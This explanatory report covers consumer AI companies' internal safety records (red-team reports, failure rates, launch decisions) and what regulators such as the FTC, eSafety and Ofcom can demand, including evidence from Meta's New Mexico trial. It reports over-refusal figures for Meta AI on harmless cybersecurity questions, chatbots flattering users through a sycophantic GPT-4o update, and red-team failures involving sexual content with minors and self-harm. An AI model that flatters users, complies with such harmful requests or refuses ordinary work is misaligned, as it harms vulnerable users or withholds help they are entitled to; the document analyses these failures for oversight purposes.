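# Internal safety records of consumer AI companies: what regulators can demand and how to audit them

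## What safety records platform companies keep and who can demand them

A consumer AI product is an AI system that a company offers directly to the public, such as ChatGPT or the Meta AI assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram. Some of these products are companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship or a character. Companies test their products before release and monitor them afterwards, producing records such as rules on what the chatbot may say, test results, launch approvals, complaints and incident logs. Most of these records stay inside the company. Regulators, courts and researchers want them because they can show what the company knew about a harm and what it did next, which nobody can learn just by using the chatbot.

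Many users are children. In a 2026 survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, according to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (2026) by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

### The trail one feature leaves

If a platform company wants its chatbot to remember what teenagers and adults told it last week, the first safety record it needs is a set of content rules. These rules state, for example, whether the chatbot may bring up a teenager's earlier remark about self-harm. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of April 2026 describes rules that sort risks into dozens of categories by severity, with additional rules for users under 18. Where the law requires it, a platform company also writes a risk assessment, which analyzes the harms the product may cause and the measures against them.

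Engineers then turn the rules into settings. They choose training data, write the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything), set filters on inputs and outputs, and decide how long the memory lasts and how minors' accounts differ. Any of these can be a mitigation measure, a change meant to make a harm rarer or milder. The evidence of these choices is in configuration files and version histories, so a regulator who asks only for "policies" may never see it.

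Companies also keep records of safety tests. In red teaming, people or programs look for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it break its rules. A good red-team report lists the prompts, the answers and which attempts succeeded. Other tests use a fixed set of prompts to measure the failure rate, the share of prompts to which the system gave a forbidden response. Meta calls this the violation rate. It keeps its test prompts out of the training data and uses a language model, calibrated against human reviewers, to judge the answers.

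If a chatbot gives 50 forbidden answers to 1,000 hostile test prompts, its failure rate is 5%. This rate does not measure prevalence, the share of real users' conversations that contain a given harm, because ordinary users do not send the same prompts. Estimating prevalence requires the company's own logs.

A launch decision is the recorded choice to release a product or version, including who approved it and what evidence they had. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a rare public account of one, for an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The results looked good in offline tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the habit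 of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good test results and launched the update.

After a rollout, the evidence is in monitoring dashboards, which track usage, ratings and the output of automated detectors. OpenAI finished rolling out an update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it could see the model's behaviour was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began fully reverting to the older version, which took about 24 hours.

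Complaints are a separate kind of record, and a low count may mean that a product is safer, that it has fewer users, or that nobody reviews the complaints. eSafety asked four companion chatbot companies how many reports they had received worldwide between July and September 2025 and confirmed as breaches of their own terms. Character.AI counted 642 about self-harm and 3,164 about pornography. Nomi counted two about self-harm and none about pornography, but it had no staff dedicated to trust and safety or moderation, and its terms did not specifically ban using the service for instruction in self-harm.

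When its product is involved in a harmful event, the company should open an internal incident record describing the event, its causes and the response. OpenAI's post on sycophancy resembles a public version of such a record. Staff warnings are harder to find, since an engineer's worry about the memory feature, for example, may exist only in a chat thread. This is why the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, counted chat messages and drafts as documents in its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) to companion chatbot companies.

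### How much of the trail gets published

Large developers publish a system card or safety report when they release a major model. Meta's report on Muse Spark, which began powering Meta AI in 2026, is more than 150 pages long and includes results unfavorable to the model. An automated attacker that adapted over several turns got Muse Spark to break Meta's content policy 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

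Meta states that it does "not provide quantitative results" for content safety, which covers everyday use of the product. It places suicide and self-harm in its highest severity tier and writes that violation rates for these were consistently below its required thresholds, but it gives neither the rates nor the thresholds. It tested the teenage experience separately before launch and published no figures for that test. The report names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the decision-makers on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, but the content-safety chapter names no approver.

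Meta's explanation is that the industry has no agreed standard for these categories and that companies' policies and methods differ. That is a fair reason to distrust company rankings, but it does not explain why Meta could not publish its own rate for each release. Meta also promises on its website that its reports will set out the evaluation results, the reasoning behind deployment decisions and "where our evaluations fell short".

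The next report, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), has less on this point. It covers the updated model behind Meta AI, but its table of contents lists no chapter on content safety or young users. Meta focused the assessment on the version it sells to software developers, reasoning that this version exposes the most functions and so sets an upper bound on the added risk. That may well hold for hacking, but the developer version is a poor guide to the risks for a fourteen-year-old using Meta AI.

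Smaller updates can leave no public trace. OpenAI describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", but the sycophantic update was routine. The company admitted that it had not proactively announced the change and had described it too briefly in its release notes. Most of what outsiders know about the decision to launch it comes from what OpenAI chose to publish afterwards.

### A model is not a product

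A consumer AI product combines a model, the trained network that produces text, with a system prompt, filters, a memory, perhaps a persona, and settings that depend on the user's age. Meta tested both the model and the product, and the product's results could not have been worked out from the model's scores. On an internal test, the bare Muse Spark model gave sycophantic answers in 62.9% of cases, compared with 50.1% for Meta AI in Thinking mode, which is built on the same model. The bare model wrongly refused 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity questions, while Meta AI refused 17.6% in Thinking mode and 30.3% in the default Instant mode.

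Personas and memory can have the opposite effect. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models given a character to play were more likely than the plain versions to comply with harmful requests early in a conversation. As the conversation went on, they refused more and drifted back towards their usual behaviour. The same character could therefore have different failure rates in a test of one opening message and a test of a long chat. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested memory, the feature in the example above, in two agent frameworks. Harmful requests succeeded about 7% more often when the system held a persona profile as well as stored memories than when it held memories alone. The increase was largest for self-harm and medical advice. These laboratory results cannot supply a failure rate for a particular app, but they are a good reason to test the app as configured.

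Responsibility for that testing depends partly on who controls each part of the system. According to *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, developers of base models rarely examine how safety varies under different persona prompts, and the platforms that write those prompts and design the memory have to test them too. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn more generally against drawing conclusions about a whole system from one component examined in isolation.

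The product also changes more often than the model. OpenAI's Sunday-night repair changed only the system prompt. Meta cautions that its results for Meta AI reflect how it behaved near launch, because the underlying system may change often. Anyone asking for a test report therefore needs to know which version, settings and type of account the testers used.

### Documents, testimony and tests

A regulator may suspect that a memory feature makes a chatbot flirt with teenagers. A red-team report from March can give the failure rate for the March version and prove that the figure existed before launch. To learn who read the report and why they went ahead, someone has to question the people involved, preferably under oath. The regulator also has to test the chatbot to establish what it does today on a fifteen-year-old's account, though a test won't show what the company knew in March.

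OpenAI writes that hands-on testers of its GPT-4o update never explicitly flagged sycophancy, so searching their notes for that word might have turned up nothing. Talking to the testers who felt uneasy would have revealed their concerns.

Sworn written answers are weaker evidence than live testimony. An official vouches for them, but the company has time to draft them carefully, and nobody can press a vague reply on the spot. The legal tools differ mainly in which of these kinds of evidence they can be used to obtain.

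### The tools for obtaining records

In the United States, the FTC has two main tools for demanding information, both described in its guide to its own powers (FTC, 2025). A 6(b) order is a compulsory questionnaire that the FTC can issue for a study, without a specific case in mind. A civil investigative demand is a subpoena for investigating a possible breach of the law, and it can require existing documents, written answers, oral testimony and physical items. The guide does not mention a power to make a company run a test while FTC staff watch.

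Discovery is the pretrial stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and can question witnesses under oath. The federal rules also let each side ask to test or sample items the other holds. Judges often restrict who may read the material, so the public tends to learn the contents when a party files them openly or shows them to a jury.

The European Commission supervises the largest online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. It can request information and fine companies for false or missing answers. It can also inspect a company's premises and ask for an explanation of how an algorithm works.

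British law goes furthest on testing. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can issue an information notice that requires a company to produce information or perform a test or demonstration. Ofcom can also watch remotely as the system's algorithms run. It can have the test done on site if it gives seven days' notice of an inspection. An audit requires 28 days' notice and lets Ofcom examine documents and equipment and interview staff who are willing. Separately, Ofcom can compel a person to attend an interview, and it can appoint an outside expert, called a "skilled person" in the Act, to report on the company.

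Data protection authorities have powers over any company that processes personal data, including one whose chatbot has a memory. In the EU and the UK, they can audit a company's processing, enter its premises and order it to supply information. They can also ask for its data protection impact assessment, a risk assessment that the company must write before starting high-risk processing.

An audit is a systematic examination of a company's records, systems and claims by a qualified party. A statute may require one, a settlement may require recurring audits by an outside firm called an assessor, or a company may volunteer for one. How much confidence the result deserves depends on the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators of AI are limited to outside testing, with the same access as an ordinary user. Few get inside access to non-public records, staff or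 systems.

| Tool | Who holds it | What it reaches | Does the public see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6(b) order | FTC | Written answers and documents, for a study | Sometimes, in a report that aggregates or anonymises confidential business data |
| Civil investigative demand | FTC | Documents, written answers, testimony, physical items | Rarely, unless a case or settlement follows |
| Discovery | Parties to a US lawsuit, including state attorneys general | Documents, written answers, sworn testimony, sometimes tests | Only what the parties file openly or use at trial |
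| EU request for information or inspection | European Commission | Documents, data, explanations, premises | Mostly through published decisions, minus business secrets |
| UK information notice | Ofcom | Information, documents, live tests and demonstrations | Seldom; Ofcom generally redacts confidential material |
| UK inspection or audit | Ofcom | Premises, equipment, documents, tests, willing staff | Seldom, on the same terms |
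| Australian transparency notice | eSafety | Written answers about a set period | Yes, in a published summary |
| Data protection powers | EU and UK privacy regulators | Records of personal data use, impact assessments, premises | Often the decision, seldom the records |
| Audit | An outside firm, under a law, settlement or contract | Whatever the terms allow | Usually a summary or redacted version, if anything |

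The Australian notice is the most limited tool on this list because eSafety relies on the companies' written answers. It still produced findings about each company by name within six months, and one of the four, Chub AI, withdrew from Australia when eSafety approached it. Ofcom can obtain far more information but disclose far less of it. Ofcom explains in its guidance that it may not release a business's information under a freedom of information request without that business's consent.

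Legal privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers made for legal advice, limits nearly all of these tools. Ofcom notes that sending information to a lawyer does not by itself make it privileged, and it expects a company that withholds material on this ground to summarise it and explain the claim. Companies may also delete records before a regulator asks for them. A retention order can prevent this by requiring a company to preserve documents, but it has to arrive before the logs expire. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted updated Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) records that Ofcom now has a narrow power of this kind for the data of a child who has died.

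## The FTC's 2025 order to seven chatbot companies

In September 2025 the FTC used its 6(b) power on seven companies with consumer chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Instagram's parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they measure, test and monitor the harm their chatbots may do to children and teenagers. It published the order as a form with a blank for the company's name, so anyone can read the questions, though not the answers. The 23 numbered questions, called specifications, cover almost every kind of record described above.

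The FTC calls the products "AI companions", but defines the term broadly enough to include ChatGPT. It covers any program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, educational advice or entertainment. A company therefore cannot leave out a homework helper on the grounds that it never marketed the product as a companion.

### Why the commissioners wanted a study

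All three sitting commissioners voted for the orders. President Trump had removed the two Democratic members earlier that year, according to Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. The commissioners gave their joint reasons in the FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information*, dated 10 September 2025. They cited press reports that some companies had released companion chatbots without adequately evaluating or monitoring the risks to children. For example, a chatbot might tell children how to commit a violent act or role-play an indecent scene with them. Children might also share sensitive information that the company could sell.

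In *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) gave as one reason for the order her concern about reports that employees might have warned their companies that they were deploying chatbots without doing enough to protect young users. Holyoak, who has since left the Commission, had already been urging it to run a 6(b) study.

*Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) begins with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT that allegedly fed his suicidal thinking. Meador also notes press articles suggesting that companies knew of some risks and kept quiet about them. He calls chatbots "products like any other", whose makers must obey consumer protection law. He writes that the Commission should not hesitate to act if later enforcement inquiries find violations.

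### Deadlines, oaths and drafts

The FTC gave each company 45 days from service to file its answers. The Commission's secretary asked in her cover letter for a phone call by 25 September to discuss timing and format (Tabor, 2025). Within 14 days of service, each company had to tell staff which information it did not hold and who held it. That requirement would cover a company whose chatbot runs on another company's model.

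An official who prepared or supervised the answers must swear to them, and federal law penalises filing a false report or failing to file one. The FTC can also ask a federal court to enforce the order, while a company can petition the FTC to limit or cancel it, according to *AI companion bots* (2025), a client briefing by the law firm DLA Piper. The commissioners authorised every compulsory tool available to the FTC in their resolution, so staff could follow up with subpoenas if the written answers were inadequate.

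Most of the order's questions cover the period from 1 January 2022, eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, until the company finishes complying. The questions about content rules, age restrictions and research on harms have no start date.

The order's definition of "document" covers drafts, chat messages, and material on wikis, task trackers and code-sharing sites, so it should include version histories and configuration files. The order also covers an employee's own phone if the employee used it for company work.

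The number of these documents the FTC sees depends on how each question is worded. In most questions, the FTC asks for "documents sufficient to show" something, which lets the company choose a representative selection. In a few, including those about staff warnings, it asks for "all documents", so the company cannot submit only the flattering ones. When the FTC asks a company to "describe in detail", the company must also list each material change since 2022, with its date and reasons.

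### What the safety questions would reveal

In Specification 10, the FTC asks how the company decided whether to allow, forbid or change the amount of sexually themed conversation, including with minors, and how it trained the chatbot accordingly. The FTC also asks for the prevalence of sexual replies in each age group. A company could not answer this with a failure rate from a red-team test, and if it had never measured prevalence, it would have to say so under oath.

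Specification 11 covers the work before release. A company must explain how it trained and red-teamed each product, and how system prompts, filters and memory shape the replies. For each age group, it must provide the prompts and filters used for the 25 most popular characters. It must also list every mitigation measure it considered or tested before release, and give its reasons for any it did not adopt. Outsiders almost never hear about the measures a company turned down. For example, if engineers proposed switching off memory for users under 18 and their managers refused, the company would have to report both the proposal and the refusal.

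A company may reject a safety measure for commercial reasons, and the FTC asks for figures that would help its staff judge whether it did. Specifications 7 and 8 require monthly revenue by age group, plans for making chat sessions longer, and the minutes that typical and heavy users spend on the product each day. Staff could see whether a company rejected a measure while its revenue from teenage users was rising.

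Specification 12 comes closest to the launch decision. For each assessment of possible harms before a release, the company has to give:

- the version and its deployment date
- the harms it looked for and found
- the main metrics and thresholds
- the mitigation measures it considered, with its reasons for rejecting any
- the job title and expertise of whoever approved deployment

The order leaves companies some room to limit their answers. They must cover a product's first version and any update with "materially different or improved" features, capabilities, accuracy or reliability, but they make the first judgment about what is material. OpenAI did not treat its sycophantic GPT-4o update as a big launch, and a company in a similar position might argue that the question did not cover such an update. The FTC's list mentions the metric and the threshold but does not expressly include the score.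 A company could therefore try to leave the score out, although a document sufficient to show an assessment ought to contain it.

The next three specifications deal with the period after release. Specification 13 requires a company to describe how it monitors for harm, for example with automated classifiers, human reviewers or complaints. Specification 14 requires a list of the measures it considered after release, with any test results and its reasons for rejecting any of them. Specification 15 requires all its rules and guidelines on what the chatbot may produce, including internal ones. The company must also account for each output it has linked to a harm or a common complaint, giving the date, the user's age group and what it did in response. Together these accounts would come close to a set of incident records.

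That last request covers only outputs the company has itself linked to a problem, so a company that reviews few conversations will have a short list. The FTC can partly correct for this by reading the answers to specification 13, which should show how hard the company looked for problems, and the staffing figures it requests in specification 3.

Specification 16 covers age restrictions. The FTC asks which age-checking methods the company uses or has considered, and why it rejected any of them. It also wants all related tests, red-team exercises and audits, and it asks what happens when a user's messages suggest that the user is a minor. A company might have an under-18 mode that works well but fail to turn it on for a child who gave a false birth date and then mentions being in seventh grade.

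In specification 17, the FTC asks for monthly complaint numbers by topic and age group, and for the complaints themselves without identifying details. It also demands all documents relating to concerns that employees or contractors raised about harms, along with the company's analysis and response. These documents could confirm or refute the reports that worried Holyoak.

Specification 19 covers research on any link between the product and a harm, or between the product and how long people use it. The company must give the dates, the people responsible, the number and ages of the subjects, the findings and any recommended actions. A/B tests count as research, and so do outside studies the company has obtained. If a product team found that a more affectionate persona kept 14-year-olds talking longer, the company would have to disclose the experiment even if the team had never considered safety.

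### A complete answer and an evasive one

A hypothetical company, Lark, has a chatbot that began flirting more after a rule change in June 2024. A complete answer to specification 10 would include the memo that proposed the change, the alternatives, and the name of the committee that chose between them. It would also state that Lark's classifier detected sexual replies in 0.3% of conversations on teenagers' accounts in May and 0.9% in July. Human checks found that the classifier missed about a quarter of such replies, so the answer would add that the true figures were higher.

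An evasive answer might read: "Lark prohibits sexual content involving minors. Sexual replies to minors account for less than 0.01% of all replies." The statistic could be true. Suppose teenagers have 5% of Lark's conversations, all conversations are equally long, and one reply in twenty is sexual in the conversations where the problem occurs. Then 0.9% of teenagers' conversations becomes 0.9% × 5% × 5%, or about 0.002% of all replies. The percentage is smaller because Lark has counted replies instead of conversations and included replies to adults in the denominator. The FTC asked for figures by age group, so its staff could reject this answer, but they would have to notice the change and press for the original numbers.

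The contrast is just as sharp for specification 12. In this example, Lark has added a memory feature to teenagers' accounts, and the FTC asks how the company decided to release it.

| The FTC asks for | Complete answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Version 4.2, deployed 3 March 2025 | "We improve the service continuously" |
| Harms found | Sexual role-play, and encouragement of self-harm when the chatbot recalled earlier chats | "We evaluate a broad range of risks" |
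| Metric and threshold | At most 1% forbidden answers to 2,000 self-harm prompts; this version gave 2.3% | "We apply rigorous internal benchmarks" |
| Rejected measure and reason | Memory off for under-18s; rejected because test sessions became 11% shorter | "We adopted the measures that best served our users" |
| Who approved release | Vice President of Product, over an objection from the Head of Youth Safety | "A cross-functional leadership group" |

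Each of the evasive answers might pass a fact-check, but none contains anything the FTC could compare with another record. From the complete answers, staff can work out that Lark launched at more than twice its own limit and whose messages from February 2025 to read. The requirement to produce documents is a partial safeguard, since a vague narrative looks bad beside a chat message in which the Head of Youth Safety objects.

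### What the order leaves out

The FTC does not ask to test a product in any of the 23 specifications. It requests no test accounts, access to models or demonstrations. FTC staff can open an account and chat like anyone else, but the order gives them no way to rerun Lark's 2,000 prompts and check whether the 2.3% figure was right. They receive the company's own answers, given under oath, and supporting documents the company has gathered.

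A company's lawyers can also negotiate over what to gather. The FTC encourages companies to propose narrower searches that would still meet its needs. Such negotiation is probably unavoidable, since a literal search for every document about every staff concern could take in millions of messages. But the public cannot know which questions the two sides have narrowed.

Legal privilege may exclude more records. A company that withholds a document must list it in a log detailed enough for FTC staff to assess the claim of privilege. Privilege over red-team results could be disputed because law firms now do this testing. DLA Piper, for example, advertises its red teaming of chatbots for legal risks in its briefing on the order. A company might argue that tests its lawyers ran are part of their legal advice, but it is far from clear that a court would accept this for the raw prompts and answers.

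Scott and Gillibrand (2026), the US senators who lead the Senate's committee on ageing, pointed out that the order divides users under 25 into several age groups but puts everyone else into one. A company could therefore answer every question without distinguishing 30-year-olds from 80-year-olds, even though the FTC's own resolution names the elderly as a vulnerable group. The senators mentioned a 76-year-old man with cognitive problems after a stroke who was fatally injured on his way to meet a chatbot he believed was a real woman. They asked the FTC for a briefing and a wider study.

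The FTC reports confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously, and it gives a company ten days' notice before disclosing a submission marked confidential. In a final report, the FTC could therefore state that "two of the companies" released a version that missed their own safety threshold, but parents would not learn whether their child's app was one of those affected.

### Still waiting for the report

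By early December 2026, almost fifteen months after issuing the orders, the FTC had published no report or interim findings. In June, Chairman Andrew Ferguson told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the companies were cooperating and that data was arriving. He expected to publish "sometime next year" (2027).

Ferguson said 6(b) studies usually take about five years, but some have been shorter. The FTC (2025) published a staff report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers in January 2025, a year after ordering the information. Its study of data practices at social media and video services ran from December 2020 to September 2024. Ferguson said the agency chose only a few companies this time so that it could publish its report before the industry changed beyond recognition.

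Meta AI now runs on Muse Spark, a model that did not exist when the FTC sent its questions. Most of the questions cover the period up to the date a company fully complies, so a late response could include newer records. A company that met the 45-day deadline would have described its products as they were in autumn 2025.

According to DLA Piper, the FTC does not use the companies' answers for law enforcement, though a study can influence which cases it brings later. Meador plainly had such cases in mind. Ferguson was more cautious, telling MLex that he did not "want to learn about the market through enforcement". He plans to rely on established law against deception and unfairness, and said the answers would help the FTC judge whether the companies' public claims were false. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had meanwhile opened at least one enforcement inquiry, sending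 civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents.

### Australia asked less and published sooner

eSafety, the Australian regulator, sent legal notices to four companion chatbot companies on 16 October 2025, five weeks after the FTC announced its orders. They were Character Technologies, Glimpse.AI (the maker of Nomi), Chai Research and Chub AI. Character Technologies is the only company that had to answer both regulators. eSafety warned that a company that failed to comply could face court proceedings and penalties of up to A$825,000 a day.

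eSafety's questions were narrower than the FTC's. They covered July to September 2025 and dealt with matters such as age checks, staffing, red teaming and filters. It did not ask who had approved a release or what employees had warned about. But some of the answers in the summary it published in March 2026 are quite specific.

eSafety learned, for instance, that Character.AI had 37 people working on trust and safety, 16 of them moderators, and that Nomi's entire company had seven employees. Character.AI and Chai said they red-teamed all the models they had in use. Nomi and Chub AI tested only some of theirs, and Chub AI changed nothing as a result. Nomi said it had held back models that failed its self-harm checks, which is the sort of launch decision the FTC asks about in specification 12. Chub AI had no tools at all for catching harmful output and relied on choosing models it thought less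 likely to produce adult content. When Australians searched for certain companions, its site told them that the law restricted some content and added: "Please use a VPN".

The companies were much vaguer about how well their safeguards worked. eSafety had asked for the error rate of each detection tool. Chub AI did not have this figure. Nomi had figures for some tools from more than a year earlier but had stopped recording them. Chai rated its error rates "high", "medium" or "low". Character.AI said its monitoring methods did not translate into such a metric, though it did measure prevalence and the accuracy of its classifiers. These replies are not necessarily evasive, since a seven-person company may not know its error rate. In that case, the useful finding is that the company sold a companion chatbot without having that information.

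eSafety did no technical tests to verify what it was told, and the summary has a contradiction that a test might have settled. Among its main findings, eSafety lists Chai as one of three services that did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. Further on, it quotes Chai as saying that a special model took over in such cases and provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". A tester could have typed a few messages into the app and seen what came back.

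Another discrepancy must come from eSafety's summary itself. eSafety writes in one place that Nomi left the output of 17% of its models unchecked for self-harm, and in another that Nomi checked only 17% and left 83% unchecked. Readers cannot tell which is right because eSafety did not publish the underlying answers.

The notices may still have had more practical effect than the FTC's order has had so far. After receiving them, Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia and removed open-ended chat for under-18s there. Chai ended free access to its companions, Nomi promised further age checks, and Chub AI blocked Australian users. The notices were not the only cause, because new industry codes that came into force on 9 March 2026 require companion chatbots either to prevent sexually explicit content or to check users' ages. When eSafety released the summary, it pointed out that a company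 that defies a direction to comply with the codes risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

In November 2026 Australia's lower house amended the Digital Duty of Care Bill so that online services would have to shield children from chatbots built to imitate intimacy and make users dependent, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. That month Julie Inman Grant, the head of eSafety, argued that companies' policies and assurances are not enough to establish whether safeguards work. She wants regulators to have the powers and technical skill to examine AI systems for themselves, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

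## Meta's red-team results in the New Mexico trial

A lawsuit in New Mexico made public three chatbot failure rates for Meta. Neither the FTC nor eSafety has published such a rate for any company. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that the design of Facebook and Instagram was addictive and exposed children to sexual predators. The original suit did not cover Meta's AI companions, which the company released in early 2024.

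### The fight over chatbot records

During discovery, Torrez's office asked for Meta's internal records on its chatbots, and Meta did not hand over everything. Business Insider's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* describes two motions the state then filed over the missing records and a subpoena for Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who claims that company lawyers interfered with research on young users' safety. Meta's lawyers wrote in emails that the documents and his testimony were irrelevant and went beyond an earlier court order.

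Meta also argued on 10 October 2025 that the request was "entirely infeasible" because fact discovery was due to close in two months and the trial to start in four, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). The state won the argument at a hearing on 7 November, though it was not yet clear which records Meta would have to produce.

Meta's objection on relevance had some merit, since the state had sued over feeds, recommendations and contact between users. But the companions ran on the same apps and talked to the same teenagers, and sexual exploitation was already central to the case. The state also had to keep requesting records after it sued, because the red-team report that later caused the most controversy is dated 6 June 2025, eighteen months after Torrez filed the suit. Requests limited to the products Meta offered in 2023 would have missed it.

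The FTC asked Meta for much the same material in September 2025, and the public has seen none of the answers. In New Mexico, some of Meta's test results became public in open court about three months after the November hearing.

### What staff warned about in 2024

A state filing that quoted emails and messages between Meta employees became public on 26 January 2026, a week before the trial opened. The main source on its contents is Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), which LexisNexis republished in full.

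In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would let adults create romantic AI characters under the age of 18. He said it was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such characters because "it sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that teenagers could end up using the companions mainly for sexual conversations.

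In another message, from February 2024, an employee reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted to stop companions from having "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and to keep adults away from underage romantic characters. According to the summary of a meeting on 20 February, he also wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations. In March, one employee wrote to another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the managers of the generative AI group had refused, calling it Zuckerberg's decision.

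Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages or memos that the state cited, so the filing shows his position only as employees understood it. That is weaker evidence than a signed launch decision or his own testimony, but it is still good evidence that child safety staff objected early and that someone turned down a specific mitigation.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents" and said that even these documents show Zuckerberg directing that explicit companions be kept from younger users. That is a fair reading of the February message, but it does not address parental controls. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports Meta's response that parents could already see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram. The company had announced further controls in October 2025. In January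 2026, 22 months after the employees' exchange, it paused teenagers' access to AI characters until an updated version was ready.

### Three failure rates and two readings

Damon McCoy, a computer scientist, testified at the trial as an expert on social media integrity systems, the tools that platforms use to find and limit abuse. Drawing on internal company documents, he told the jury on 16 February that Meta had released chatbot features and its short-video service Reels without proper testing (Hughes, 2026, *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*).

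One of them was the report of 6 June 2025. Its results reached the wider public the same day through Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). Meta's red team had recorded these failure rates:

| Category of test | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

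Meta replied that red teaming is designed to provoke failures and that it never launched the product in question. McCoy had read the document as describing a product already in use.

If Meta held the product back because of these results, the report shows its safety process working. If the product was already in use, Meta had let people talk to a chatbot that broke its rules in most of the hostile tests on three of the most serious subjects. A version number, a deployment date and the record of the launch decision would probably show which happened, but Meta has not published them. Axios's headline follows Meta's account.

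Even if Meta is right, teenagers could use its other AI characters in June 2025, because the company did not pause their access until January 2026. Meta has published no figure for how those characters performed on the same prompts. Two months after McCoy's testimony, it released its safety report on the Muse Spark model and again left out its failure rates for suicide and self-harm.

Red teamers do set out to cause failures, but that argument has limits. Bryan Biedscheid, the presiding judge, noticed that Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its age checks and other safety tools. Yet when the subject turned to chatbots, he wrote, the company "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using them as intended. He concluded that teenagers and others would predictably use a chatbot mischievously or maliciously. A fourteen-year-old may well type something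 close to a red teamer's prompt, out of curiosity or on a dare. The failure rate indicates how the chatbot is likely to respond to such a prompt, but not how many fourteen-year-olds would type one.

### Why 66.8% is not the share of harmful conversations

The first figure is a failure rate from red-team tests. It does not mean that two thirds of children's conversations with the chatbot involved sexual exploitation. The failure rate and the prevalence of such conversations can move in opposite directions.

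Lark, the invented company from the section on the FTC, has a red team that writes 1,000 prompts about self-harm, many of them phrased to get past the filters. The chatbot gives forbidden answers to 548 of them. In the same month, teenagers have a million conversations with the chatbot, and self-harm comes up in 4,000 of them. Most of these teenagers don't try to get past the filters, so the chatbot gives a forbidden answer in only 5% of the 4,000 conversations. That is 200 conversations, or 0.02% of the million.

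Lark then retrains the model and also adds an affectionate persona that teenagers like to confide in:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden answers to 1,000 hostile prompts | 548 | 200 |
| Failure rate | 54.8% | 20% |
| Teenagers' conversations in a month | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Conversations that touch on self-harm | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of those with a forbidden answer | 5% | 2% |
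| Conversations with a forbidden answer | 200 | 800 |
| Prevalence | 0.02% | 0.08% |

The failure rate has fallen by more than half, so Lark could truthfully announce that its chatbot had become much harder to trick. But the prevalence of dangerous answers in teenagers' conversations has quadrupled, and this increase would not show up in the red-team results. Prevalence isn't enough by itself either, because someone who saw only the first month's figure might decide that 0.02% was negligible and leave a serious weakness in place.

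Meta regularly publishes Community Standards Enforcement Reports, which estimate the prevalence of social media posts that break its rules. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness on reducing harm from social media platforms, testified at the trial that these reports reflect Meta's "own ability to detect problems" and not how common the problems are. The judge found the reports insufficient to inform young users of the risks, and hard to reach because Meta's home page had no direct link to the site that holds them. A prevalence figure for chatbot conversations would have the weakness Lubin described if it counted only what Meta's classifiers caught.

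### What the percentages leave out

To judge how bad the three results are, a reader would need several facts that are missing from the public account:

- **The number and source of the prompts.** If each prompt counted once, the rounding shows that 66.8% needs at least 184 of them, while 63.6% could be 7 failures out of 11. Experts may have written the prompts, a program may have generated them, or the testers may have taken them from real conversations. The last would bring the failure rate closer to ordinary use.
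- **The length of each attempt.** The testers may have sent single messages or held long chats.
- **The grading.** Human reviewers or another language model may have marked the answers. It also matters whether a failure meant detailed instructions for self-harm or an answer that merely lacked a helpline number.
- **The mix within each category.** The second category combines sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate. A rate of 63.6% could hide a very high rate for one and a low rate for another.
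- **The version and the age setting.** The testers may have used a bare model, an adult account or a teenager's account with all its filters switched on.
- **The repairs.** A failure rate from June could be out of date by July if engineers fixed the faults and ran the same prompts again. Without a retest, nobody can tell whether the repairs worked.

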